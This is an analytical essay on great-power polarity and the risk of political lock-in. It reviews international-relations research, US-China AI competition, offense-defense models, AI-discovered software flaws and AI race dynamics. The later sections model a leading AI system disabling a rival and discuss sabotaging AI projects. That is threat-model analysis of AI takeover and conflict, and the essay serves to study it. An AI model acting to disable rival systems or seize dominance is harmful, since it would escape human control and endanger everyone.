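Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, defined a stable system as one that will probably keep its essential characteristics, avoid domination by a single nation, retain most of its members and avoid large-scale war. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, defined stability more narrowly, as the absence of wars and major crises. Neither definition covers whether each power's own government can change. Peace among the great powers, the survival of the same powers and continuity in how each is governed are separate, so an order can achieve one without another.

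Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia were the great powers of Europe in 1815 and still were in 1870. This list of powers stayed stable while the government of France changed from a restored monarchy to a more liberal one, then to a republic, an empire and another republic.

The great powers also fought no major war with one another from 1815 to 1853, and for much of that time they cooperated against revolution. Austrian troops restored the absolute power of the king of Naples in 1821, French troops did the same for the king of Spain in 1823, and Russian troops helped crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849. The First World War, by contrast, destroyed Austria-Hungary and brought down the rulers of Germany and Russia, though what replaced them was not reliably better.

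Mearsheimer's own figures show how much the Cold War's stability depends on what "stable" means. He writes that the two world wars killed about 50 million Europeans, while the two European conflicts between 1945 and 1990 probably killed no more than 15,000. About 10,000 of those died in 1956, when the Soviet army put down another Hungarian revolution. This is a minor exception to a long peace if one is counting wars, but it is one of the main events of the period for anyone worried about lock-in, because a superpower stopped a country from changing how it was governed. Mearsheimer acknowledges in a footnote that the Soviet occupation denied Eastern Europeans basic freedoms, but he leaves human rights out of his comparison.

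Of the three kinds of stability, only continuity in government bears directly on lock-in, and too much of it is the danger. Peace between the powers and the survival of each power matter indirectly, because a great war might leave one victor in charge of everything, and a power that has disappeared cannot restrain anybody. A bipolar order is more vulnerable to losing a power than a multipolar one. Suppose each power has a 30 percent chance of collapsing over some long period, independently of the others, and that no new power replaces it. The chance that fewer than two remain at the end is 51 percent if there were two powers at the start, and about 3 percent if there were five.

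### The case for two powers

Kenneth Waltz made the classic case for bipolarity in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964). He argued that two dominant powers each know who their main opponent is, so they watch each other closely and have fewer chances to misjudge each other's strength. They also don't depend on their allies. In 1914 Germany had one important ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, and felt it had to back that ally against Serbia. In 1956 the United States could force Britain and France to abandon their attack on the Suez Canal because it could defend itself without them. Waltz (2000) still held that competition among many powers is more complicated because they are less certain of one another's capabilities.

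Mearsheimer adds that several powers can gang up on one, and that alliances against an aggressor form slowly. Each member would like the others to carry the burden, and some think they can stay out of the fight. The aggressor may see a chance to win before the alliance is ready. With two powers, neither can pass the burden to anyone else, so the weaker one has to build up its own strength, which tends to keep the two roughly equal.

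Mearsheimer used this theory in 1990 to predict that Europe would become much more prone to war if the Soviet Union and the United States both withdrew their forces. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a policy paper that defends multipolarity, calls such predictions highly inaccurate. But his forecast depended on both countries withdrawing, and American forces stayed in Europe, so it was never really tested.

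He also mentions a serious drawback of bipolarity but does not dwell on it. In a bipolar order, the great powers generally demand allegiance from smaller states, which have little opportunity to play one off against the other and struggle to keep their autonomy. With more great powers, a small state can change partners or stay unattached. Bipolarity may therefore prevent wars partly by removing the choices that would let a weaker country govern itself differently.

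Dale Copeland disputes the claim about war too. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that the most dangerous state is a strong one that expects to decline and would rather fight now than later. If it has one rival, it only has to beat that rival, so it may attack even when the two are about equal. If it has several, it might face a coalition, and any power that stayed neutral would gain while the others exhausted themselves, so it would need to be much stronger than each of them to take the risk. On this view, a bipolar order is safe only as long as both powers expect to hold their position.

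### The case for many

Among *N* powers there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might go to war. Two powers form one pair, five form ten, and eight form twenty-eight. Mearsheimer takes this as a reason to expect more wars when there are many powers.

Deutsch and Singer started from the same arithmetic but noticed that attention is limited. Among *N* powers, one that divides its attention equally can give each rival only 1/(*N* − 1) of it, which is all of it with one rival and a quarter with four. They reasoned that a state must give another some minimum share of its attention before the two drift toward armed conflict. If that minimum were 20 percent, seven powers dividing their attention equally would never reach it, because each could give any other only about 17 percent. Divided attention should also slow arms races, since a state need not assume that all of a neighbor's new weapons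 are meant for it. And when an opponent on one issue is an ally on the next, lasting hatreds are harder to form.

Whether the extra pairs or the divided attention matters more depends on how quickly the danger in each pair falls as the powers pay each other less attention. If the danger is proportional to the attention one power pays the other, going from two powers to five multiplies the total danger by 10 × 1/4, or 2.5. But if both sides have to be preoccupied with each other, so that the danger is proportional to the product of their attention, the total is multiplied by 10 × 1/16, or about 0.6, and five powers are safer than two. Neither assumption is obviously right, and real powers don't divide their attention equally. Before 1914, Britain had many possible rivals but worried mostly about Germany.

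Waltz replied that divided attention makes mistakes more likely, and this remains the main disagreement. In Deutsch and Singer's model, even a multipolar system eventually destroys itself, though a tight bipolar one is less stable at every stage. They hoped the growing number of powers in the 1960s would allow time to find something more dependable.

### What five centuries of wars can settle

Researchers have tested these arguments on the wars of the great powers, with conflicting results. *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (Thompson, 1986) examined each year from 1494 to 1983 and found that war among the leading powers was least likely when one power dominated, slightly more likely under two and much more likely under several. Over shorter periods, however, bipolarity was sometimes as war-prone as multipolarity. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* (Nilsson, 2021) used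 data from 1816 to 1992 and found initial support for longer wars when there are more powers.

Other studies found no effect. In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, Bueno de Mesquita (1978) tested the standard hypotheses on a century and a half of wars and found no support for them, though tightening alliances were associated with war in the twentieth century. In *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) examined European crises from 1816 to 1965. Neither the number of powers, the distribution of strength nor the tightness of the blocs appeared to affect the risk of war.

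Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, suggests how Waltz and his critics could both be partly right. He measured the concentration of power separately from the pattern of alliances, about every five years from 1815 to 1965. He counted power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Wars were no rarer when power was bipolar, but they were usually smaller. Three-quarters of the wars under bipolar power were of low magnitude, while three-quarters of those under multipolar power were of high magnitude. The pattern of alliances was almost unrelated to the concentration of power. Wars tended to follow a loosening of alliances in the nineteenth century and a hardening of alliances into blocs in the twentieth.

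These findings count against the Stimson Center's suggestion that multipolarity mostly brings civil wars and small conflicts, and that great powers are less likely to fight. But Wayman's result depends heavily on the two world wars, both of which happened in years he classes as multipolar, and it weakens if he moves the cutoff between large and small wars.

Hopf's *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991) objected that Waltz relied on three cases, the periods before the two world wars and the Cold War. Hopf looked instead at Europe from 1495 to 1559. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), he compared the years before and after 1521. Charles V gathered Spain, Austria, the Low Countries and much of Italy under his rule in this period, leaving his empire and the Ottomans far stronger than everyone else. War was about as frequent afterwards as before.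 Hopf concluded that what mattered was the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to take something compared with protecting it. He included leaders' beliefs about war in this balance, as well as their weapons.

More data of the same kind would not help much. The political scientist Jack Levy, who ran his own test in *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (1985), had earlier compiled a widely used list of 119 wars involving a great power between 1495 and 1975. Because the number of great powers changes slowly, those wars come from only a few distinct systems. Wars between major powers are also rare, beginning in only 6 of the 140 years for which Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman had complete data. At that rate, 45 years of peace would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the Cold War's record would not be very surprising even if bipolarity had no effect. Nineteenth-century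 Europe, with five or six great powers, also had periods of 38 and 43 years without a major war.

Researchers disagree about which systems were bipolar. The Stimson Center notes that three studies classify the world of 1919 differently, as unipolar, evenly multipolar and unevenly multipolar. Waltz thought that, at least since Napoleon, the world had been bipolar only after 1945, while Wayman's measure classifies about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 as bipolar. Ancient Greece can support either side of the stability debate, depending on how it is classified. Copeland treats the war between Athens and Sparta as a failure of a bipolar system, but Wayman calls the same system multipolar because each city felt that it needed its allies to survive.

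Nuclear weapons also make the history harder to interpret, because they appeared at almost the same time as the Cold War's two superpowers. Either the weapons or having only two superpowers could explain why those superpowers never fought each other directly. The history is enough to rule out the claim that two powers are always safer, or that many always are, but it doesn't show which would be safer in a world with both nuclear weapons and advanced AI.

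None of these tests measured changes in government. Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) comes closer to the question of lock-in by linking waves of domestic reform in the twentieth century to sudden shifts in power between countries. Democracy spread after the victories of 1918, fascism after the Depression weakened the democracies, both communism and democracy after 1945, and democracy again after the Soviet collapse. States imitated the winners, accepted their help or gave in to their force. If Gunitsky is right, the rise and fall of powers may matter more than their number in keeping an order open to change. Such shifts can also spread bad governments.

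### The two AI powers

Scholars disagree about how many great powers there are today. Motin (2024) counts China, Russia and the United States. The Stimson Center describes an "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China lead but countries such as Japan, India, Germany and Turkey also matter. It cites a calculation that the American and communist camps together produced 88 percent of world income in 1950, and that the same countries now produce 57 percent.

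AI computing power is much more concentrated than income. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Some studies call a system unipolar when one state holds half of its resources, and by that rule AI computing was unipolar in 2025.

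Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from Europe, but the best Chinese models were close behind the American ones in quality. In early 2024 the leading American model scored about 9 percent higher than its Chinese counterpart on Chatbot Arena, and a year later the gap was under 2 percent. Chinese developers still trailed by some months in late 2026, and no third country was comparably close in all areas.

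China also has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. A Chinese company short of chips may therefore have power to spare, while an American company with chips may have to wait for a grid connection.

Mearsheimer counts a state as a pole if it has a reasonable prospect of defending itself against the strongest state by its own efforts. China qualifies because of its nuclear weapons and industry, whatever its share of AI chips. Russia also qualifies because of its nuclear arsenal, but it has no AI developers near the frontier. The most accurate description for late 2026 is probably that three states are too strong militarily for any other state to command, two of them compete at the frontier of AI, and one of those two has most of the computing power. This could change if an AI lead became large enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, or if one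 state sabotaged another's AI projects.

If Copeland is right, the trend in the gap between the two powers matters as much as its present size. If American leaders thought they were about to lose their lead, or Chinese leaders thought that lead was about to become permanent, either might take risks they would avoid in a steady rivalry. With only two contenders, neither would have to worry much about a third power gaining from a fight between them.

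### Export controls

The American government has tried to preserve its lead by restricting what China can buy. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the limits. The Netherlands has refused to let the Dutch company ASML sell China its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which no other company makes.

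The policy has since changed several times. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in the summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much faster chip, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged their companies from buying Nvidia's products, in order to build up domestic suppliers. Those suppliers were still small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

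China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on exporting them, then suspended most of these for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met. Through US limits on chips and Chinese limits on minerals, each country can hurt the other but cannot command it.

The controls have mixed effects on the risk of lock-in. If they work, they widen the American lead and bring the world closer to a single AI power. If they fail by pushing China to build everything itself, they make the two powers more independent of each other. That would protect each from the other's pressure but also cut some of the trade and contact through which ideas cross borders.

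### Europe, the Gulf and other middle powers

Several middle powers control something the leaders need. Besides ASML's machines, the leaders rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and on South Korean companies, which make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. This control gives the middle powers bargaining power but not independence. Taiwan could not defend itself alone against China, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say over who can buy them.

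Europe has tried to build its own computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By the middle of that year the American company xAI had about twice as many chips at one site in Memphis as a single gigafactory would have. European developers such as France's Mistral offer governments an alternative to American and Chinese models, although they also train their models mostly on American chips.

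The Gulf states have used their money and energy to get chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November the American government let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. This largely fits Mearsheimer's expectation that in a bipolar order the great powers demand allegiance and smaller states struggle to stay unattached.

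Allies could not take access for granted either. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have given eighteen close allies nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, including Poland and Israel. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. A middle power that depends on American chips is subject to such decisions, whether they tighten or loosen access.

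Open Chinese models give these countries a second source of AI, but the two sources may differ in their political assumptions as well as their price. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center has an obvious interest in that result, and American models presumably reflect American assumptions that it did not look for. If there are only two main suppliers of AI, even a country with its own army and elections may have only two sets of assumptions to choose between, unless it can afford to retrain the models.

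Middle powers can also make agreements without the two leaders. In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the agreement includes some of the companies that build the strongest models but not the governments that could order those companies to act differently. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

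### Whether companies count as poles

Counting companies instead of states makes the rivalry look more multipolar. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI compete in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete in China. But by Mearsheimer's test, no company is a pole, because none could defend itself against the American or the Chinese government. Companies would become poles only if states lost the ability to overrule them.

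Companies can't easily change sides either. In 2025 the AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy it. The Chinese government responded by investigating whether the sale had broken its export rules. In Wayman's terms, companies add many actors to the AI rivalry, but most of them stay in one of two clusters.

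## When can weaker powers hold out against stronger ones?

A state can stay independent without matching its strongest rival. It may survive because attacking it takes far more resources than defending it, or because it can hurt a conqueror so badly that winning isn't worthwhile. Allies can help with either. How long weaker powers can hold out depends partly on weapons and software that AI is now changing.

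### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states that only want to keep what they have still arm against one another because much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. When Germany built a strong fleet, the British took it as preparation for an invasion.

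Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is the offense-defense balance. If defense has the advantage, a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar, so arms races tend to die down. The other is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress cannot invade anybody, but a tank can either defend a border or cross it. Together they give four possible worlds:

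| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be secure |
| **Weapons for attack and defense look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to a world in which defense has the advantage but states can't tell offensive postures from defensive ones. When defense is strong, fairly small states can hold off larger ones or make conquest not worth the losses. When offense is strong, wars are quick and states have to find allies in advance, which pushes them toward two blocs. He added that when conquest is easy, rulers also crush independent powers at home, such as feudal barons.

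A weaker power can sometimes get a defensive advantage by treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Without fortified bases there, an American fleet would have had great difficulty attacking Japan. The arrangement suited Japan only while it wanted security more than expansion, and Japan left the naval treaties in 1936.

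### Why the balance is hard to measure

Jervis's main example, the outbreak of war in 1914, depends on what leaders believed. They expected a short war that would reward whoever struck first, although trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and challenged the usual view that some of these favored offense and others defense. He concluded that technology occasionally favors one or the other, but that leaders' perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This conclusion challenges Jervis's account of why wars start, but it matters less for whether a weak state survives an attack.

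Biddle's objection also applies to survival. *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (Biddle, 2001) argues that the offense-defense balance depends mainly on the strategy and tactics armies choose, not on technology. In 1940 Germany had fewer tanks than France but defeated it in six weeks, largely because it used them better. If Biddle is right, a list of a country's weapons is not enough to judge how safe it is. Jervis had faced the same difficulty after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which cheap missiles destroyed many tanks and aircraft. He could not firmly judge whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

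A stronger offense may also not always be worse for states. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterring an attack takes a lot of weapons and any war is long and destructive. With a large offensive advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and less destructive. That may be better for the people living through them, but it's worse for anyone relying on rivals to prevent lock-in, because short, decisive wars can quickly eliminate rivals.

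### How strong a conqueror has to be

Suppose an attacker needs *L* times the defender's strength to win, and one power has a share *s* of the world's total strength. All the others together have 1 − *s*, so it can defeat them combined if *s* > *L*(1 − *s*), which is the same as

*s* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If attackers need a three-to-one advantage, a would-be conqueror must have more than 75 percent of the world's strength. If attack and defense are equally easy, it needs more than 50 percent. If an attacker can win with half the defender's strength, anything over a third is enough, so two powers could each be strong enough to conquer everyone else. Each would then have a strong reason to strike first.

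These figures assume that everyone else fights together. If only a fraction *c* of their combined strength takes part, *cL* replaces *L* in the formula. At three to one, the threshold falls from 75 percent to 60 percent if half of the others' strength stays out, and to 50 percent if two-thirds does.

An attacker needs even less strength if it fights its rivals one at a time. Suppose that one power has 40 percent of the world's strength, three others have 20 percent each, and *L* is 1.4. The strongest power can't beat the other three together, which would take 58 percent, but it needs only 28 percent to beat one of them alone. If it conquers one and takes over all its strength, it has 60 percent and can defeat the remaining two even if they unite. In practice, conquest uses up some of the winner's strength, and occupied people don't usually fight hard for their occupiers. Rivals therefore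 have more time to unite than this example suggests, but Rome's neighbors still didn't do so in time.

The formula also treats strength as a single number, although computing power is only one source of military power. The United States had about three-quarters of tracked AI computing power in 2025, the share an attacker would need if winning took a three-to-one advantage. That doesn't mean it could have conquered the world, since several other countries have nuclear weapons.

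### When both sides spend more

The ratio *L* can change even if the weapons stay the same. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models an invasion along a front with several points where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker packs as many troops as will fit into one point, then another, until it runs out.

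In the worked example, the defender spreads its army evenly over ten points, and the attacker must outnumber the defenders at a point by two to one to break through. A division is the largest force that fits at one point. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses 0.2 of it, and gets 0.8 through. With larger but still equal armies, the attacker gets 1.2 divisions through when each side has three, 0.8 when each has four, and none when each has five.

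To get one full division through, an attacker would need 1.4 times the defender's strength against one division, 0.9 times against two, and 2.2 times against four and a half. Against five it would fail at any strength, because there is no room to mass enough troops. A small country's safety therefore depends on whether it has enough troops to cover its border, as well as on how its army compares with its neighbor's. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line. These French fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany went around them.

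Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and an attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If both sides find 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws. If both find 50, it can expect 25. If both find 90, it can expect 9 again, and if both find all 100, it has none. Better tools for finding flaws would then help attackers at first and defenders later. The defender also benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

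Missile defense probably doesn't reach the stage at which more spending favors the defender. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, 4 percent of the missiles get through. An attack with 10 missiles will probably fail, but if the attacker launches 1,000, about 40 will get through despite the defender's 2,000 interceptors. The defender can't fix this by launching ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

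### A race between attack and defense

In a conflict between advanced AI systems, a head start might matter more than the size of either side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in their draft, which they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two systems become powerful one after the other. The leader plans an attack that would disable the other permanently, while the laggard prepares a defense that would stop it. Let *A* be the time an attack takes to prepare, *D* the time a defense takes, and *G* the gap between the two systems. The leader wins and the world becomes unipolar if

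*A* < *D* + *G*.

The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both. To prevent a single winner, a defense has to be faster than an attack by more than the time gap between the two systems. In the model, the chance of a single winner is roughly 0.3 percent if the gap is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days, and a defense takes about 3. A single winner is almost certain if the gap is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days, and a defense takes 3.

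Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that limiting the systems' resources could help the laggard. Suppose the leader needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and the laggard needs 50 days to prepare a defense but starts 51 days later. The leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defense each take 50 percent longer, the leader needs 150 days and the laggard is ready after 126. Speeding up both sides can have the opposite effect. With a gap of only 20 days, the laggard in the original example survives. But if AI makes attack and defense ten times faster while the gap stays at 20 days, the leader needs 10 days and the laggard 25. The best open models lag the best closed ones by some months, which would be a very long gap if attacks took days.

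Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems decide whether attacking is worth it. A leader has more reason to hold back if it expects a failed attack to bring sanctions or retaliation, or if it isn't sure it is the leader. More rivals also help, because the leader is less likely to defeat them all. A system with a 90 percent chance of defeating each of nine others has only a 39 percent chance of defeating all nine, if the outcomes are independent. They would not be independent if the nine were copies of one model with the same weaknesses, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that greater variety among systems would make it harder for one to defeat all the others. They also warn that having more AI projects makes it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems at all.

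The model's biggest weakness is that it ends after one round. A finished defense or a successful attack permanently settles whether the laggard is protected or disabled, whereas real defenders have to keep fixing their defenses and victims often recover. The model also rules out bargaining. Strength matters only through its effect on time, so a small company that is ten days ahead could defeat a superpower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would be too much like a conventional war for the model to fit, and the same is true of a war between two states that use AI.

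They also suspect that attacks are quicker to prepare than defenses, partly because cybersecurity seems to favor attackers. But they note Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that this could reverse with enough investment.

### Software flaws in 2026

Investment in finding software flaws has grown enormously, so we can check which stage the contest has reached. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article on findings by that company's security researchers, that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 total, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI.

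So far attackers have exploited only a small part of this. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws exploited stayed near 1.4 percent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, defenders still face twice as many exploited flaws. Google's researchers, who evidently use a stricter standard, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The new flaws are also serious. About half of those that AI discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

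Software flaws are being fixed much more slowly than they are being found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent were marked as fixed, though some of the others were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some without anyone updating the ledger.

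Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fixed only half, an attacker could still use 50 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example after both sides had found them all. More searching would not make the defenders safe, because they would lack the people and time to fix what they found.

A software fix can also help attackers. Google's researchers think the rise in exploitation comes mostly from flaws that already have a fix. Hackers can use AI to compare a program before and after an update, work out what the update changed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A rich country's agencies might update within days, while a poorer country's hospitals could take months. But a fix is almost free to copy, so a weak country can benefit from the strongest companies' work, unless a stronger government finds a flaw and keeps it secret to use later.

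### Drones, pathogens and nuclear weapons

The war in Ukraine shows how cheap weapons can help a weaker state. Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, but it used missiles and sea drones to push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. On land, drones on both sides made it dangerous to gather troops and vehicles near the front, which an attacker has to do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But Russia also sent hundreds of drones a night against Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine relied heavily on foreign money and weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe think larger drone swarms would help attackers at first. They might later help defenders, if a defender could fill the air around a target with its own drones.

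Biological weapons are a poor tool for conquest, since a pathogen can't hold territory and may spread back to the attacker's own people. But a weak state or a small group could still use a biological weapon to threaten a strong state. Defense is slow. COVID-19 vaccines arrived in a record time of less than a year, but by then the virus had spread around the world.

Nuclear weapons have been the most reliable protection for weaker states. A state doesn't have to stop an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker in return. Jervis treated this as equivalent to a strong defensive advantage. He also considered it fairly cheap, since in the 1970s the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. He thought missile submarines were especially good for stability because they are hard to find and not much use for destroying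 another country's submarines.

But a weaker state's arsenal has to survive a first strike. Suppose it has 50 warheads and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is still a 92 percent chance that at least one survives. If better sensors and faster analysis raise the attacker's success rate to 99 percent, that chance falls to 39 percent. Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that rapid technological change will weaken deterrence in this century. A state that fears losing its weapons can build more, hide them better or plan to fire sooner, but firing sooner makes an accidental war more likely.

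### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, they argued, its rivals would try to stop it. They could hack the project, corrupt its training or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it already roughly described the great powers' position.

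Acting before the leader was ready to attack would appeal to a weaker power because it wouldn't have to build an equally good AI system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model doesn't allow such early action.

Critics soon objected that rivals would have to know how far a project had got, even though a breakthrough in algorithms can happen without any visible new construction. Rivals would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the threat would deter only if states drew clearer and earlier red lines. A threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country also may not be believable, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

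Sabotage might not cause enough delay either. The Stuxnet attack, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its work in many places. Anthropic's figures on its own training suggest that 30,000 chips are enough to train a model near the frontier in about three months. If so, a government could hide such a project or spread it across several sites.

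The risk of lock-in also depends on who can threaten sabotage. Perhaps a handful of states could seriously damage an American or Chinese AI project, while either of those countries could sabotage almost anyone else's. A system meant to keep one power from getting too far ahead could therefore prevent other countries from catching up with the leaders.

### Building defenses first

Vitalik Buterin would rather make attacks fail than threaten retaliation. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for speeding up technologies that favor defense, an approach known as defensive acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that can be mathematically proven secure. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously both the danger that AI would kill everyone and the danger that a powerful organization set up to prevent this would become an inescapable tyranny. Better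 defenses appeal to him partly because they would reduce the need for such an organization.

Some of this work is useful whatever one thinks of multipolarity. A hospital air filter stops germs and threatens no one, so it belongs in Jervis's safest world. Most AI can also help attackers. A model that finds a flaw for a company to fix can find the same flaw for a thief, and whether the company is safer depends on who gets access first and how quickly the company acts. Developers can help by giving defenders early access, but this also lets them decide which countries and companies count as defenders.

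Buterin himself doubts that defenses would be enough if AI progress came in sudden leaps, because whoever made the first leap could get far ahead of everyone else. Strong defenses that work also protect bad governments as well as good ones, and could freeze every border where it is. If Cambodia had been impossible to invade in 1978, the Vietnamese army could not have driven out the Khmer Rouge.

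## Does rivalry bring races and wars worse than the entrenchment it prevents?

A world of rivals can avoid permanent dictatorship and still end in disaster. Rivals may cut corners on a dangerous technology because they fear coming second, or end up in a war that none of them wanted. If either killed everyone, the extinction would be more permanent than any dictatorship. Rivalry is therefore a good safeguard only if it reduces the risk of entrenchment by more than it increases the risk of such a disaster.

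### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

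A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. If *μ* is large, the race depends mostly on capability, but if *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

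Consider *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

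or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by making its own AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know more. At *e* = 0.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 6, two teams | *μ* = 6, five teams |
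|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

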